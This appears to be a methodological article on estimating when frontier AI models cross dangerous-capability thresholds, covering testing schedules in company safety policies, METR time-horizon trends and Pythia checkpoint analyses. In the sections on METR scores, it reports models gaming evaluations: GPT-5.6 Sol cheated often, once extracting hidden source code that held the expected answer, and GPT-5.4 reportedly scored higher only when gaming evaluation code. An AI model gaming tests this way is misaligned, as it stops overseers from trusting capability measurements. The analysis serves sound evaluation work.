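Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets no fixed interval between assessments. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff compare checkpoints with the last fully assessed one after each round of post-training (training that follows the initial training on large data sets). They look at the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, among other things. Google does a new full assessment if the version is materially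 more capable and it believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Both conditions depend on staff's view of the model's capabilities, so the schedule is informative by design.

OpenAI ties its tests to stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates models and safeguards during research, internal use and external release, and that a model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company wants evaluations it can run more often, because it can now improve models without a major new training run. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the same policy, describes a plan to combine these frequent tests with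 rigorous "Deep Dives" at longer intervals. If a result from the frequent tests prompts a Deep Dive, an analyst needs the results of both.

OpenAI already suspected that Astra was at the Critical level before running the additional evaluations, so the gap before the September 1 declaration is weak evidence of how often OpenAI normally tests.

An alarm can also lead a company to slow development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work because of Astra's possible cyber capabilities, and that by August 18 it was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to limit further training when a model had fallen just short of a threshold. Measures like these postpone later crossings, so the growth rate after an alarm may differ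 from what it would have been without one.

Rules on when to evaluate models are common but far from universal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine company policies that address evaluation frequency and twelve that cover safeguards for released models.

### Why not test everyone on fixed dates?

Full tests take staff and computing power, and evaluators can date crossings more precisely by testing when one is likely. Imagine that they can afford four tests a year. A crossing has an 80% chance of coming in the three months after a large training run and a 20% chance of coming in the other nine. Quarterly tests would give first-pass dates 1.5 months late on average. With two tests in the first three months and two in the rest of the year, the average falls to

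(0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 2.25) = 1.05 months.

This schedule depends only on the date of the training run, so an analyst can correct for it. Testing only after somebody notices a jump is riskier, because the jump may go unnoticed. The next table assumes that staff notice 70% of crossings and run a test two weeks later, and that the other 30% go untested until the next regular test.

| Schedule | Mean delay | Longest delay |
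|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| After a noticed jump, otherwise every 12 months | 2.15 months | 12 months |
| After a noticed jump, otherwise every 6 months | 1.25 months | 6 months |

Regular tests therefore matter even when staff are good at spotting jumps in capability. With a six-month limit between tests, triggered testing has a shorter average delay than quarterly testing and may need fewer tests, but its longest delay is twice as long. For a dangerous capability, the longest delay probably matters more.

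*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded the policies of twelve companies, calls for safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, which is also a good reason not to wait for a noticed jump in capability before testing. It found that most companies leave themselves discretion over important decisions with phrases such as "as appropriate". On risk analysis and evaluation, the median score was 17%, and a company that copied its peers' best commitment on every criterion would have scored only 39%. The grades predate the 2026 policies described above and measure written commitments, so some companies may test more than their policies require.

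### Safety buffers

The safety buffers described earlier, which set an alert below the real threshold, also guard against late tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* introduced early warning evaluations to cover the gap between rounds of testing.

How long a buffer lasts depends on how fast models improve. If effective compute grows by a factor of g per year, a k-fold increase takes

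12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months.

If compute grows tenfold per year, a fourfold increase takes 12 × ln(4)/ln(10), or about 7 months, so Anthropic's six-month rule would have applied first. The compute trigger comes first only if growth exceeds 16-fold per year, which is fourfold every six months.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer. The table combines that buffer with the later triggers of fourfold growth or six months, although the company never used them together.

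| Yearly growth in effective compute | Fourfold growth takes | Sixfold growth takes | Time left at the first trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 16-fold | 6.0 months | 7.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

The last column is the time available for testing and for responding to the result. The 81-fold row comes from an example in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in which doubling the pace of progress raises growth from 9-fold to 81-fold. At that pace, a month of testing would leave a few days to put safeguards in place. Above about 130-fold growth, the model could cross the threshold before testing finished.

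All of this assumes smooth growth, but most of a year's growth may come from one training run, which could use up the buffer in weeks unless staff test checkpoints along the way. It is also hard to know how much effective compute separates a model from a dangerous capability. Anthropic admits that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It dropped the buffer requirement in 2024 because the science of evaluations was not advanced enough to predict the right buffer size with confidence.

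An alert is a separate, lower threshold, and its crossing date has its own interval. Suppose a model line is below the alert in March and above it in June, but a fuller assessment in June finds it still below the real threshold. The alert crossing then lies in (March, June], while the real crossing is right-censored at June. Google's framework also lets the company move an alert if it finds that a model has reached it but remains far from the real threshold. Dates on which models reached "the alert" may then refer to different levels.

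### Models that outside evaluators skip

Outside evaluators also choose which models to test. METR warns readers not to treat its time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI, but sometimes measures a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. On September 2, 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

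These models are not obviously weak. GPT-5.5 did about as well on AISI's simulated company network as Claude Mythos Preview had at first, so METR's chart may date some crossings too late.

The effect on the estimate depends on why a model is missing. Suppose that a developer releases models in February, April and June. The February model fails, the June model passes, and the evaluator skips April's. If the April model seemed to have an even chance of passing, the public crossing is equally likely to have come in April or June. But suppose the evaluator skips 60% of models that would fail and 30% of those that would pass, because it looks for notable releases. The chance that the April model would have passed is then

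0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 1/3,

and June becomes the more likely date.

Selection could work in the opposite direction for very strong models. METR publishes only estimates it can stand behind, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a model that is too strong for those tasks is harder to measure well. If evaluators skipped 60% of the models that would pass and 30% of those that would fail, the chance for April would rise to two-thirds. METR doesn't give a reason for each missing model, so an analyst should try both assumptions.

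### Modeling the tests and the crossing together

A joint model estimates when a line crosses and how the crossing changes the chance of a test. In a simple version, tests occur at rate a before the crossing and at rate b afterwards. If the line fails at month 0 and has its next test at month R, which it passes, the likelihood of a crossing at month u is

f(u) × exp(−au) × exp(−b(R − u)) × b.

Here f(u) is the probability density of the crossing date. The two exponential terms are the probabilities of no test before the crossing and no test between the crossing and month R. The final b is the rate of testing at month R, when the test occurred. If a equals b, the test dates carry no information and the result is the ordinary interval likelihood, apart from a constant.

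If every crossing date was equally likely beforehand and the average wait for a test before the crossing was six months, the estimate for the line with the interval (0, 6.5] depends heavily on the average wait after the crossing.

| Average wait for a test after the crossing | Estimated crossing (month) |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.96 |
| 6 months | 3.25 |
| 3 months | 3.83 |
| 1 month | 5.33 |
| 2 weeks | 5.95 |

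The estimate almost matches the true date, month 6, if the wait is two weeks, but it is the midpoint again if the wait is six months. We can't tell from the interval which row to use, because nobody observed the crossing. The waiting time has to come from elsewhere, such as a developer's records of why it ordered each test. A one-line note such as "scheduled" or "large jump in coding scores" would help more here than a more elaborate model.

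Repeated, inexpensive measurements can supply some of the same information. Liang and colleagues discuss joint models that connect a patient's repeated measurements with the date of an interval-censored event. For AI models, monthly benchmark scores could serve as the repeated measurements, especially if those scores prompted the full tests. Liang and colleagues caution that joint models depend on their assumptions and often take a lot of computing. The assumptions would be hard to check with only a handful of model lines.

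### Weighting by the chance of a test

Another remedy gives more weight to tests that were unlikely to happen. Suppose that 50 models are available, 10 of which have shown a jump in benchmark scores. Evaluators test 9 of those 10, and 8 pass. They test only 8 of the other 40, and 1 passes. The raw pass rate is 9 out of 17, or 53%. But each tested model without a jump stands for five such models, and each tested model with one stands for 10/9. The weighted estimate is

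(8 × 10/9 + 1 × 5) / 50 = 28%.

This works if the evaluators chose which models to test at random within each group, or at least for reasons unrelated to whether a model would pass. Every kind of model must also have some chance of being tested, because weighting can't make up for a kind that nobody tests. Rarely tested models also have a large influence on the estimate, so one more pass among the models without a jump would raise it by ten percentage points.

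Weighting a pass rate on a single day is simpler than weighting crossing dates. Liang and colleagues note that an existing weighting method for right-censored data doesn't carry over directly when tests reveal events only at intervals. Their method compares similar patients with slightly different biopsy dates, since a biopsy may fall just before progression in one patient and just after it in another. To account for patients who leave the study as soon as a biopsy is positive, it uses each positive biopsy together with the negative one before it. The method requires many similar subjects and biopsy dates that are unrelated to progression, so it would not correct for an evaluation schedule that depends on noticed jumps in capability.

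Evaluators could make the weights much more reliable by also picking some models or test dates at random, because they would know exactly how likely each of those tests was. Even a few random tests would give some idea of how often the deliberately chosen ones miss a crossing.

### Trying other positions within the interval

Without records of why tests took place, an analyst can still see how much the answer depends on the schedule. Let

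T = L + θ(R − L),

where θ is the position of the crossing within its interval. The last-fail date is θ = 0, the midpoint is θ = 0.5 and the first-pass date is θ = 1. For the five invented model lines from earlier, the median crossing is 3 + 3θ months. If evaluators tested mostly on suspicion, θ might be around 0.9, which puts the median at month 5.7 instead of 4.5.

Estimated growth rates are most sensitive to a change in θ over time. Suppose a model line's time horizon passes one level in (0, 6] and a level 16 times as high in (18, 24], with time in months. Midpoints put the two crossings 18 months apart, or 4.5 months for each of the four doublings. Any other θ gives the same answer if it applies to both intervals. But if the developer tested on fixed dates at first and later tested only after noticing a jump, θ might rise from 0.5 to nearly 1. The crossings would then be about 21 months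 apart and the doubling time about 5.25 months, so using midpoints would overstate the growth rate by about 17%.

Worst-case bounds don't require even the assumption about θ. Each crossing can fall anywhere in its interval, so the two crossings could be 12 to 24 months apart, which gives a doubling time between 3 and 6 months. These bounds hold for any schedule, as long as the tests are accurate.

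The same approach can include models that nobody tested. Two or three of the five invented lines were still below the threshold at month 4. If there are also two untested lines, the share below the threshold is between 2/7 and 5/7. With only a few frontier developers and unexplained test dates, the pass and fail results may not support a narrower range than this. An analyst who reports one should state which assumption about the schedule narrowed it.

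## Dating a crossing from a fitted capability curve

These ranges are wide partly because pass/fail results omit how far each score was from the threshold. An analyst who has the scores can fit a curve to them and find when the curve reaches the threshold.

The simplest curve is a straight line,

y = a + bt,

where y is capability, t is the date and b is the growth rate. Setting y equal to the threshold y* gives the crossing date:

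t* = (y* − a)/b.

If a measure grows exponentially, as METR's time horizon roughly does, y should be its logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, 1/b is the doubling time.

METR's January 2026 table lists four record-setting models from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 24, 60 minutes), o3 (April 16, 121 minutes), GPT-5 (August 7, 214 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 320 minutes). The best-fitting exponential curve through them doubles every 120 days and reaches 8 hours in mid-January 2026.

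The uncertainty in a and b carries over to the date:

Var(t*) ≈ [Var(a) + t*² Var(b) + 2t* Cov(a, b)] / b².

The covariance term matters because a steeper fitted line usually starts lower, so the errors in its slope and starting point partly cancel. The standard error is 44 days. With four models, a 95% range extends 4.3 standard errors either way, or about six months. That range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that b is known fairly well. Fieller's method, an exact calculation for ratios, gives a lopsided range from September 2025 to September 2028. The range extends so late because the four scores are also consistent with a shallow line that takes years to reach 8 hours.

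Each score also has its own error. If a measured horizon is too long by a factor of k, the date it implies is too early by log₂(k) doubling times. Opus 4.5's 95% interval, 170 to 729 minutes, spans 2.1 doublings, or about eight months of progress at 120 days per doubling.

Analysts can include these errors by repeatedly drawing new scores at random, refitting the line and solving for t*. But METR gives its models largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen all the horizons together. METR computes each model's interval separately, so to estimate the uncertainty of a trend, analysts would do better to draw one new set of tasks each time and recompute every model's horizon from it.

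### When did models reach eight hours?

Opus 4.5 measured 320 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days later on February 5, 2026, measured 11 hours 59 minutes. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives

73 × log(480/320) / log(719/320) = 37 days,

which puts the crossing on December 31. But no new Claude model came out that day. A public frontier made up of these two models crossed on February 5, and the December date describes only an imagined smooth path between them.

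The figure for Opus 4.5 also needs correcting. In March, METR (2026) removed a penalty term that had made its fitted success curves too shallow. The fix shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the corrected figure for Opus 4.5 should be between 256 and 320 minutes. The lower value moves the interpolated date to January 7. The Opus 4.6 figure of 11 hours 59 minutes already includes the fix.

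OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, between the two Claude models. It had a shorter horizon than Opus 4.6, which METR called the top model in its March note. If GPT-5.2 measured between 5 hours 20 minutes and 8 hours, interpolating from it to Opus 4.6 gives a crossing date between December 11 and January 8, and the public frontier still crossed 8 hours on February 5. If it measured more than 8 hours, the public frontier crossed on December 11 instead.

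Measurement error also affects the public date, since Opus 4.5's interval already contains 8 hours. If we treat the interval as a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the chance that Opus 4.5 had crossed is about 15%, or 5% if the full 20% correction applies. We can use such chances to calculate the probability that the public frontier crossed on a given release day. Suppose, leaving out GPT-5.2, that Opus 4.5 had a 10% chance of being above 8 hours and Opus 4.6 an 80% chance. If the two errors were independent, the crossing came on November 24 with probability 10%, on February 5 with probability 72% (0.9 × 0.8), and later with probability 18%. Because the models share tasks, their errors are not independent, and the 72% is probably somewhat too high.

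### How firm is the twelve-hour measurement?

A time horizon is itself a point on a fitted curve. METR models the chance that an AI completes a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (m/h)^β),

where m is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR's January update raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

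The fit for Opus 4.6 is sensitive because its horizon is close to the end of this range.

| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Above 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | yes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h | yes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | no |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | no |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | no |

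In the second row, better results on short tasks make the horizon shorter, which is counterintuitive. It happens because when a model fails a few tasks that should be trivial for it, the fitted curve becomes shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

Errors in task lengths matter because the longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates. METR found that 80% of individual human times fell within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. To correct for these errors, METR adds more noise to the data, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It considers the result very uncertain. The correction made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so if it is right, the latest growth is smaller than the uncorrected horizons suggest.

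The private-only figure is low because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction, so an estimate of 12 hours could mean anywhere from 6 to 24. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the main contributors to its time-horizon paper had already warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

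If Opus 4.6 fell short of 8 hours, the first public model to cross was a later release. One candidate is GPT-5.4, released in March. An AI-generated news article, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports that METR measured it at 5.7 hours under standard scoring and 13 hours if cheating counts as success. The article isn't strong evidence, but if its numbers are right, whether GPT-5.4 crossed 8 hours depends on the scoring rule. METR hasn't given a time horizon for two of the next candidates, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

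### Steps in the public frontier

Epoch AI's capabilities index covers more models and shows how much a smooth trend can differ from the public frontier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini set a record of 136.6 points in September 2024, and o1 raised it to 142.7 on December 17. Public models therefore first crossed every threshold between those scores on December 17, although a gain of that size takes about five months at the index's trend of 14 points a year. Interpolating between the two scores would date a threshold of 140 to early November, six weeks before any public model reached it.

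Small measurement errors can move the crossing date from one model's release to another's. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 153.0 to 157.2, making it the first model to cross a threshold of 155. If its true score were a tenth of a point lower, the date would move eight weeks, to the release of GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, but a fitted line would barely change.

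Taking the best score so far also favors models that were lucky in testing. Suppose five models are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, about what Epoch's interval for GPT-5.2 Pro implies. The highest of the five scores will be 1.5 points too high on average, which is a little over a month of progress. Like a constant delay, a constant excess doesn't change growth rates. But if developers release more and more models of similar strength, the excess grows and progress looks faster than it is.

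### Different windows, different dates

METR's January update gave three doubling times for the same series, depending on where the data begin. The last two columns below extend each trend from Opus 4.5's original 320 minutes. (The fitted lines do not pass exactly through that point.)

| Data since | Doubling time | Date of reaching 8 hours | Horizon predicted for February 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | March 19, 2026 | 6.9 hours |
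| 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | February 8, 2026 | 7.9 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 15, 2026 | 9.4 hours |

The dates are two months apart, even though the threshold was only 0.58 of a doubling away. For a threshold four doublings away, they would differ by more than 14 months. Opus 4.5's correction would also push the dates back, by up to four weeks at the fastest rate and nine weeks at the slowest.

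One model can't settle which window is right, and the window that best predicted Opus 4.6 depends on which tasks are counted. On the full task set, Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours, which was above all three predictions and closest to the 89-day trend. On private tasks alone, it measured 7.2 hours, which was closest to the 196-day trend. Opus 4.5's private-only score may also differ slightly from 320 minutes, since private-only results are generally within 5% to 10% of the full ones.

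A longer window gives more data but assumes that growth was constant throughout. A shorter one can capture a real change in growth, but it has fewer models and is more sensitive to changes in how often models are tested. METR gave no interval for its 89-day estimate. I would give the date from each window unless there is a reason, independent of the fit, to think that growth changed at a particular time.

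Changing the tasks can shift the estimated crossing date as much as changing the fitting window. On METR's previous suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, compared with 131 on the new suite, and Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes, compared with 320. The previous suite's figures give an 8-hour crossing on March 25, more than six weeks later than the new suite's. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the fitted line steeper. METR believes the new suite is better but probably measures a slightly different trend.

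### Breaks in the trend

If growth changes speed at some date τ, a line with a bend fits better than a straight one:

y = a + b₁t + (b₂ − b₁) × max(0, t − τ).

The growth rate is b₁ before τ and b₂ after it. Epoch AI fitted this curve to 17 record scores on its index from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for τ and chose April 8, 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The fitted growth rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

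An analyst who missed such a bend would date later crossings much too late. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.25 in April 2024. Extrapolating from that score gives a 140-point crossing in October 2025 at the earlier rate and in February 2025 at the later rate. The public frontier reached 140 points with o1 in December 2024.

Epoch's evidence for a bend is fairly good. By the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, the bent line has 13.5 times as much support as the straight one. By the stricter Bayesian criterion, the ratio is 5.7. The bent line also scored better in 80% to 90% of resampled data sets, depending on the criterion. Both ratios are probably somewhat too high, because searching 5,000 dates for the bend creates more chances to fit noise than a penalty for one extra parameter corrects for.

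The date of the bend is much less certain. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the growth rate may have risen by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. An analyst should therefore let the date of the bend vary along with the slopes when computing a range for t*. Epoch also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which steepens continuously and has no bend.

Epoch's later analysis of the same period instead fits separate lines to reasoning models, which gain 14 points a year, and other models, which gain 6. When o1-mini appeared in September 2024, it scored almost 7 points above the best earlier model. Under this description, the frontier jumped and thresholds of 131 to 136 were all crossed that day. A bent line has no jump, so it spreads those crossings over several months.

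### Scores near the top of the scale

Extrapolation is especially unreliable when models can complete nearly all of a test's tasks. In a progress report, METR (2026) called its expanded suite nearly saturated as early as February, and in May it added a warning about measurements above 16 hours.

The estimates can vary widely, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

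| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than 4.5 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR considers none of the three figures robust and believes, based on other evidence, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

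All three point estimates exceed 8 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably crossed that threshold, though the standard interval doesn't quite establish it. Whether it crossed a 32-hour threshold depends on the scoring rule.

Scores at a test's ceiling should enter a trend as lower bounds. Suppose that models with true time horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours come out four months apart, starting in month 0, but the test can't measure beyond 16 hours. If the analyst records the last two as 16 hours, the fitted doubling time is 8 months instead of 4, and the estimated 32-hour crossing moves from month 12 to month 21. Leaving out the last two models would avoid this error here, but with noisy scores, it would mainly remove the models that did best and make growth look too slow.

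A censored regression uses such scores without pretending to know them exactly. A measured score contributes its usual probability density to the likelihood. A score known only to be at least c contributes

Φ((a + bt − c)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the typical distance of models from the line. This is the probability that a model released at time t exceeds c. In the example, it allows the line to continue above 16 hours and recovers the four-month doubling time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a cautious bound is 5 hours, the bottom of the interval under standard scoring. That adds almost nothing to a trend that was already above 5 hours, which seems about right for a measurement its own makers don't trust.

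METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation report on Claude Opus 5.5 dated September 22, 2026. The report is worth checking for a newer measurement before refitting the trend.

### Are all doublings equally hard?

A straight line on a logarithmic scale also assumes that each doubling of the horizon represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Instead of assuming a straight-line relation between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it, they fitted a flexible curve shared by all the AI models. A second version also estimates each task's difficulty separately and allows for similarities between related tasks.

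They found that f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In the flat range, a small error in a model's estimated ability becomes a large error in its horizon, because the horizon error is roughly the ability error divided by the slope of f. This makes crossing dates for a 10-minute threshold much less certain than the straight-line fit implies.

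Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly GPT-4-era models, and some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide, so the re-analysis has little bearing on whether Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours. It does affect trends that start in 2023, because they begin with GPT-4-era models.

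Repeated runs on the same task also appear to add less information than their number implies. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons, and their own estimates of the models' underlying ability, after rescaling, almost exactly match METR's horizons. But they question whether the relation between human time and difficulty will stay nearly linear for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours. If the curve flattens there, horizons could lengthen quickly with little improvement in the models, and if it steepens, growth in horizons could slow while the models improve as fast as before. Extrapolated crossing dates for week-long or month-long tasks therefore depend on the difficulty of tasks not yet in the suite.

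## Training runs, saved checkpoints and retests of older models

A fitted curve only estimates what happened between two tests. If the developer saved checkpoints of the model from that period, evaluators can test those. The spacing of the checkpoints then limits how precisely evaluators can date a threshold crossing, as the spacing of evaluations does for released models.

Pythia, a family of small open models, has unusually good records. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model: at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens).

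In relative terms, this grid is coarse early on and fine near the end. The step number roughly doubles from each checkpoint to the next between steps 512 and 2,000, while the last two checkpoints differ by less than 1%. The coarse part matters because small models learn a lot there. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia models begin to give better than random answers at around step 1,000.

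### Finding a crossing by binary search

Baherwani and colleagues studied 50 Pythia runs, ten per model size. Testing every checkpoint would have taken 7,700 tests per task. Binary search cut this to at most 450. They tested each run's final checkpoint and, if it passed, ran up to eight more tests to find the first checkpoint that passed. They dated each crossing to the midpoint between the last failing checkpoint and the first passing one, which after step 1,000 is off by at most 500 steps.

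Binary search doesn't bias the date if a run keeps the ability once it has gained it. Although the search chooses each test based on earlier results, as an informative schedule would, it ends at the same two neighboring checkpoints that a full sweep would have found.

Runs that never pass need more care. An average over only the runs that passed leaves out the slowest ones, and since these were all among the smaller models, it makes small models look faster than they are. The finding that larger models learn earlier would survive this bias. (A model that allows for subjects that never cross could include these runs.)

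The number of runs that never pass also depends on the task's wording. Baherwani and colleagues dated each ability from a single example. All ten of the 410-million-parameter runs could copy the original example's string by the end of training, but only seven appear in a comparison limited to runs that could copy every string tried. Even in those seven, the date varied from string to string.

In the runs that van der Wal and colleagues released, the seed determines both the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches. Differences in crossing dates among the ten runs per size may therefore come from either source.

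### When an ability does not last

If a run gains an ability, loses it and regains it, binary search can find the later crossing instead of the first. For example, a run might pass from step 3,000 to step 20,000, fail through step 60,000, and pass from step 61,000 onward. The search first tests step 66,000, which passes, and then step 28,000, which fails. It therefore tests no checkpoints before step 28,000 and dates the crossing to step 60,500 instead of step 2,500. If the run had lost the ability permanently, it would have failed at the final checkpoint and been recorded as never having gained it.

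Baherwani and colleagues checked that this didn't happen on their tasks, but it does happen on others. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint by Howe, tracked the attention heads that copy repeated text. (Attention heads select which earlier tokens a model uses.) In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the copying score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 at 67 billion tokens, or about step 32,000. That drop counts as losing the ability if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.3.

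Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed copying heads in three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The copying ability seems to have weakened during training in Pythia and OLMoE, although Xu describes it as stable even as the heads responsible for it change. Soon after copying appeared, disabling certain heads lowered accuracy on an artificial copying test by about 10 percentage points, so accuracy must have been at least about 10%. By the end of training it was only 4% to 5%. Someone searching for the first checkpoint with 10% accuracy would start from the final one and wrongly conclude that the model had never reached it.

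Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on broader tests also fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except 410 million parameters, with the largest drops in the smallest models. They link the drops to a known weakness of small models, so large models may not show them.

Answers to single questions are even less stable. At step 10,000, a run's answers agreed only moderately with its final ones, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.5. With four equally likely options, this means that more than a third of the answers changed, though many of these were probably guesses.

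Testing a few extra checkpoints at random takes little extra work and helps catch cases where a model loses an ability after first gaining it. If the model lacks the ability at a fifth of the checkpoints after that point, testing ten of them at random gives an 89% chance of including at least one where the ability is missing.

### How coarse grids hide differences between runs

Howe also trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed, and tested them often during training. A run counted as having learned to copy once its advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. An advantage of 2 nats means giving the correct token about 7.4 times as much probability. The runs crossed this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

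With checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, these 30 crossings would fall into three intervals. Many studies of Pythia use even fewer checkpoints to save computing power. van der Wal and colleagues tested 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) mostly uses six. With each of these sets of checkpoints, the crossings in Howe's runs would have fallen into the following intervals.

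| Checkpoints | Intervals containing the 30 crossings (steps) |
|---|---|
| All 154 | (5,000, 6,000], (6,000, 7,000], (7,000, 8,000] |
| *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* | (4,000, 6,000], (6,000, 8,000] |
| Xu, Pythia 1B | (3,000, 10,000] |
| van der Wal and colleagues | (3,000, 13,000] |
| *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* | (1,000, 10,000] |

On the last three grids, all 30 runs would appear to have crossed the threshold at the same time. Most of these studies had other aims, and their grids may have suited those aims well. But anyone who reuses their results to estimate when an ability appeared can only place it within the same wide intervals.

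The same problem may explain why Howe's five Pythia suites all seemed to learn copying at step 1,000, since the previous checkpoint is at step 512. The slowest of Howe's own runs took 1.31 times as many steps as the fastest. Step 1,000 is 1.95 times as far into training as step 512, so the suites could vary as much as those runs did and still all appear to learn copying at step 1,000. Howe acknowledges that the spacing of the public checkpoints limits how precise these dates are.

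Howe had planned to date each crossing to the point where a run reached half its maximum score. But an outlier late in one run raised that maximum, which moved both the threshold and the crossing date. Fixed thresholds, such as 2 nats, avoid this problem.

### Comparing runs saved on different grids

Saving checkpoints at different intervals can create apparent differences between runs. If two runs both gain an ability at step 5,200, but one is saved every 1,000 steps and the other every 10,000, their first passing checkpoints are at steps 6,000 and 10,000. The second run then appears to have needed two-thirds more training. If the estimate is instead the midpoint of the save interval in which the ability appeared, the results are steps 5,500 and 5,000, and the second run appears slightly faster.

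The easiest remedy is to use only checkpoints that both runs have. Both crossings then fall in (0, 10,000], which removes the false difference but makes the first run's estimate less precise. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) compares Pythia models on a shared grid of 123 checkpoints from step 7,000 to step 129,000. Starting at step 7,000 avoids a gap in one model's public training log, which lacks the first 2,000 steps. But it also makes the grid useless for dating early abilities such as copying text, which most of the models Howe tested could do long before step 7,000.

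Different model families often have no checkpoints at the same token counts, so analysts have to compare intervals. By Howe's 2-nat rule, the Pythia models learned to copy after between 1.07 and 2.1 billion training tokens, OLMo after between 8 and 12 billion, and OLMo-2 after between 1 and 21 billion. Pythia needed fewer tokens than OLMo, but OLMo-2 could have needed fewer than both, more than both, or a number in between.

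Intervals also affect how much we can conclude from Xu's results. Xu finds that copying heads formed 10 to 20 times earlier, in tokens, than attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text. Xu compares the first checkpoint at which each model had at least three copying heads with the first at which half of its heads were sinks.

| Model | Three copying heads (billion tokens) | Half of heads are sinks (billion tokens) | Ratio of the second date to the first |
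|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | (10, 23] | (117, 264] | 5 to 26 |
| OLMoE | (0, 20] | (104, 419] | more than 5 |

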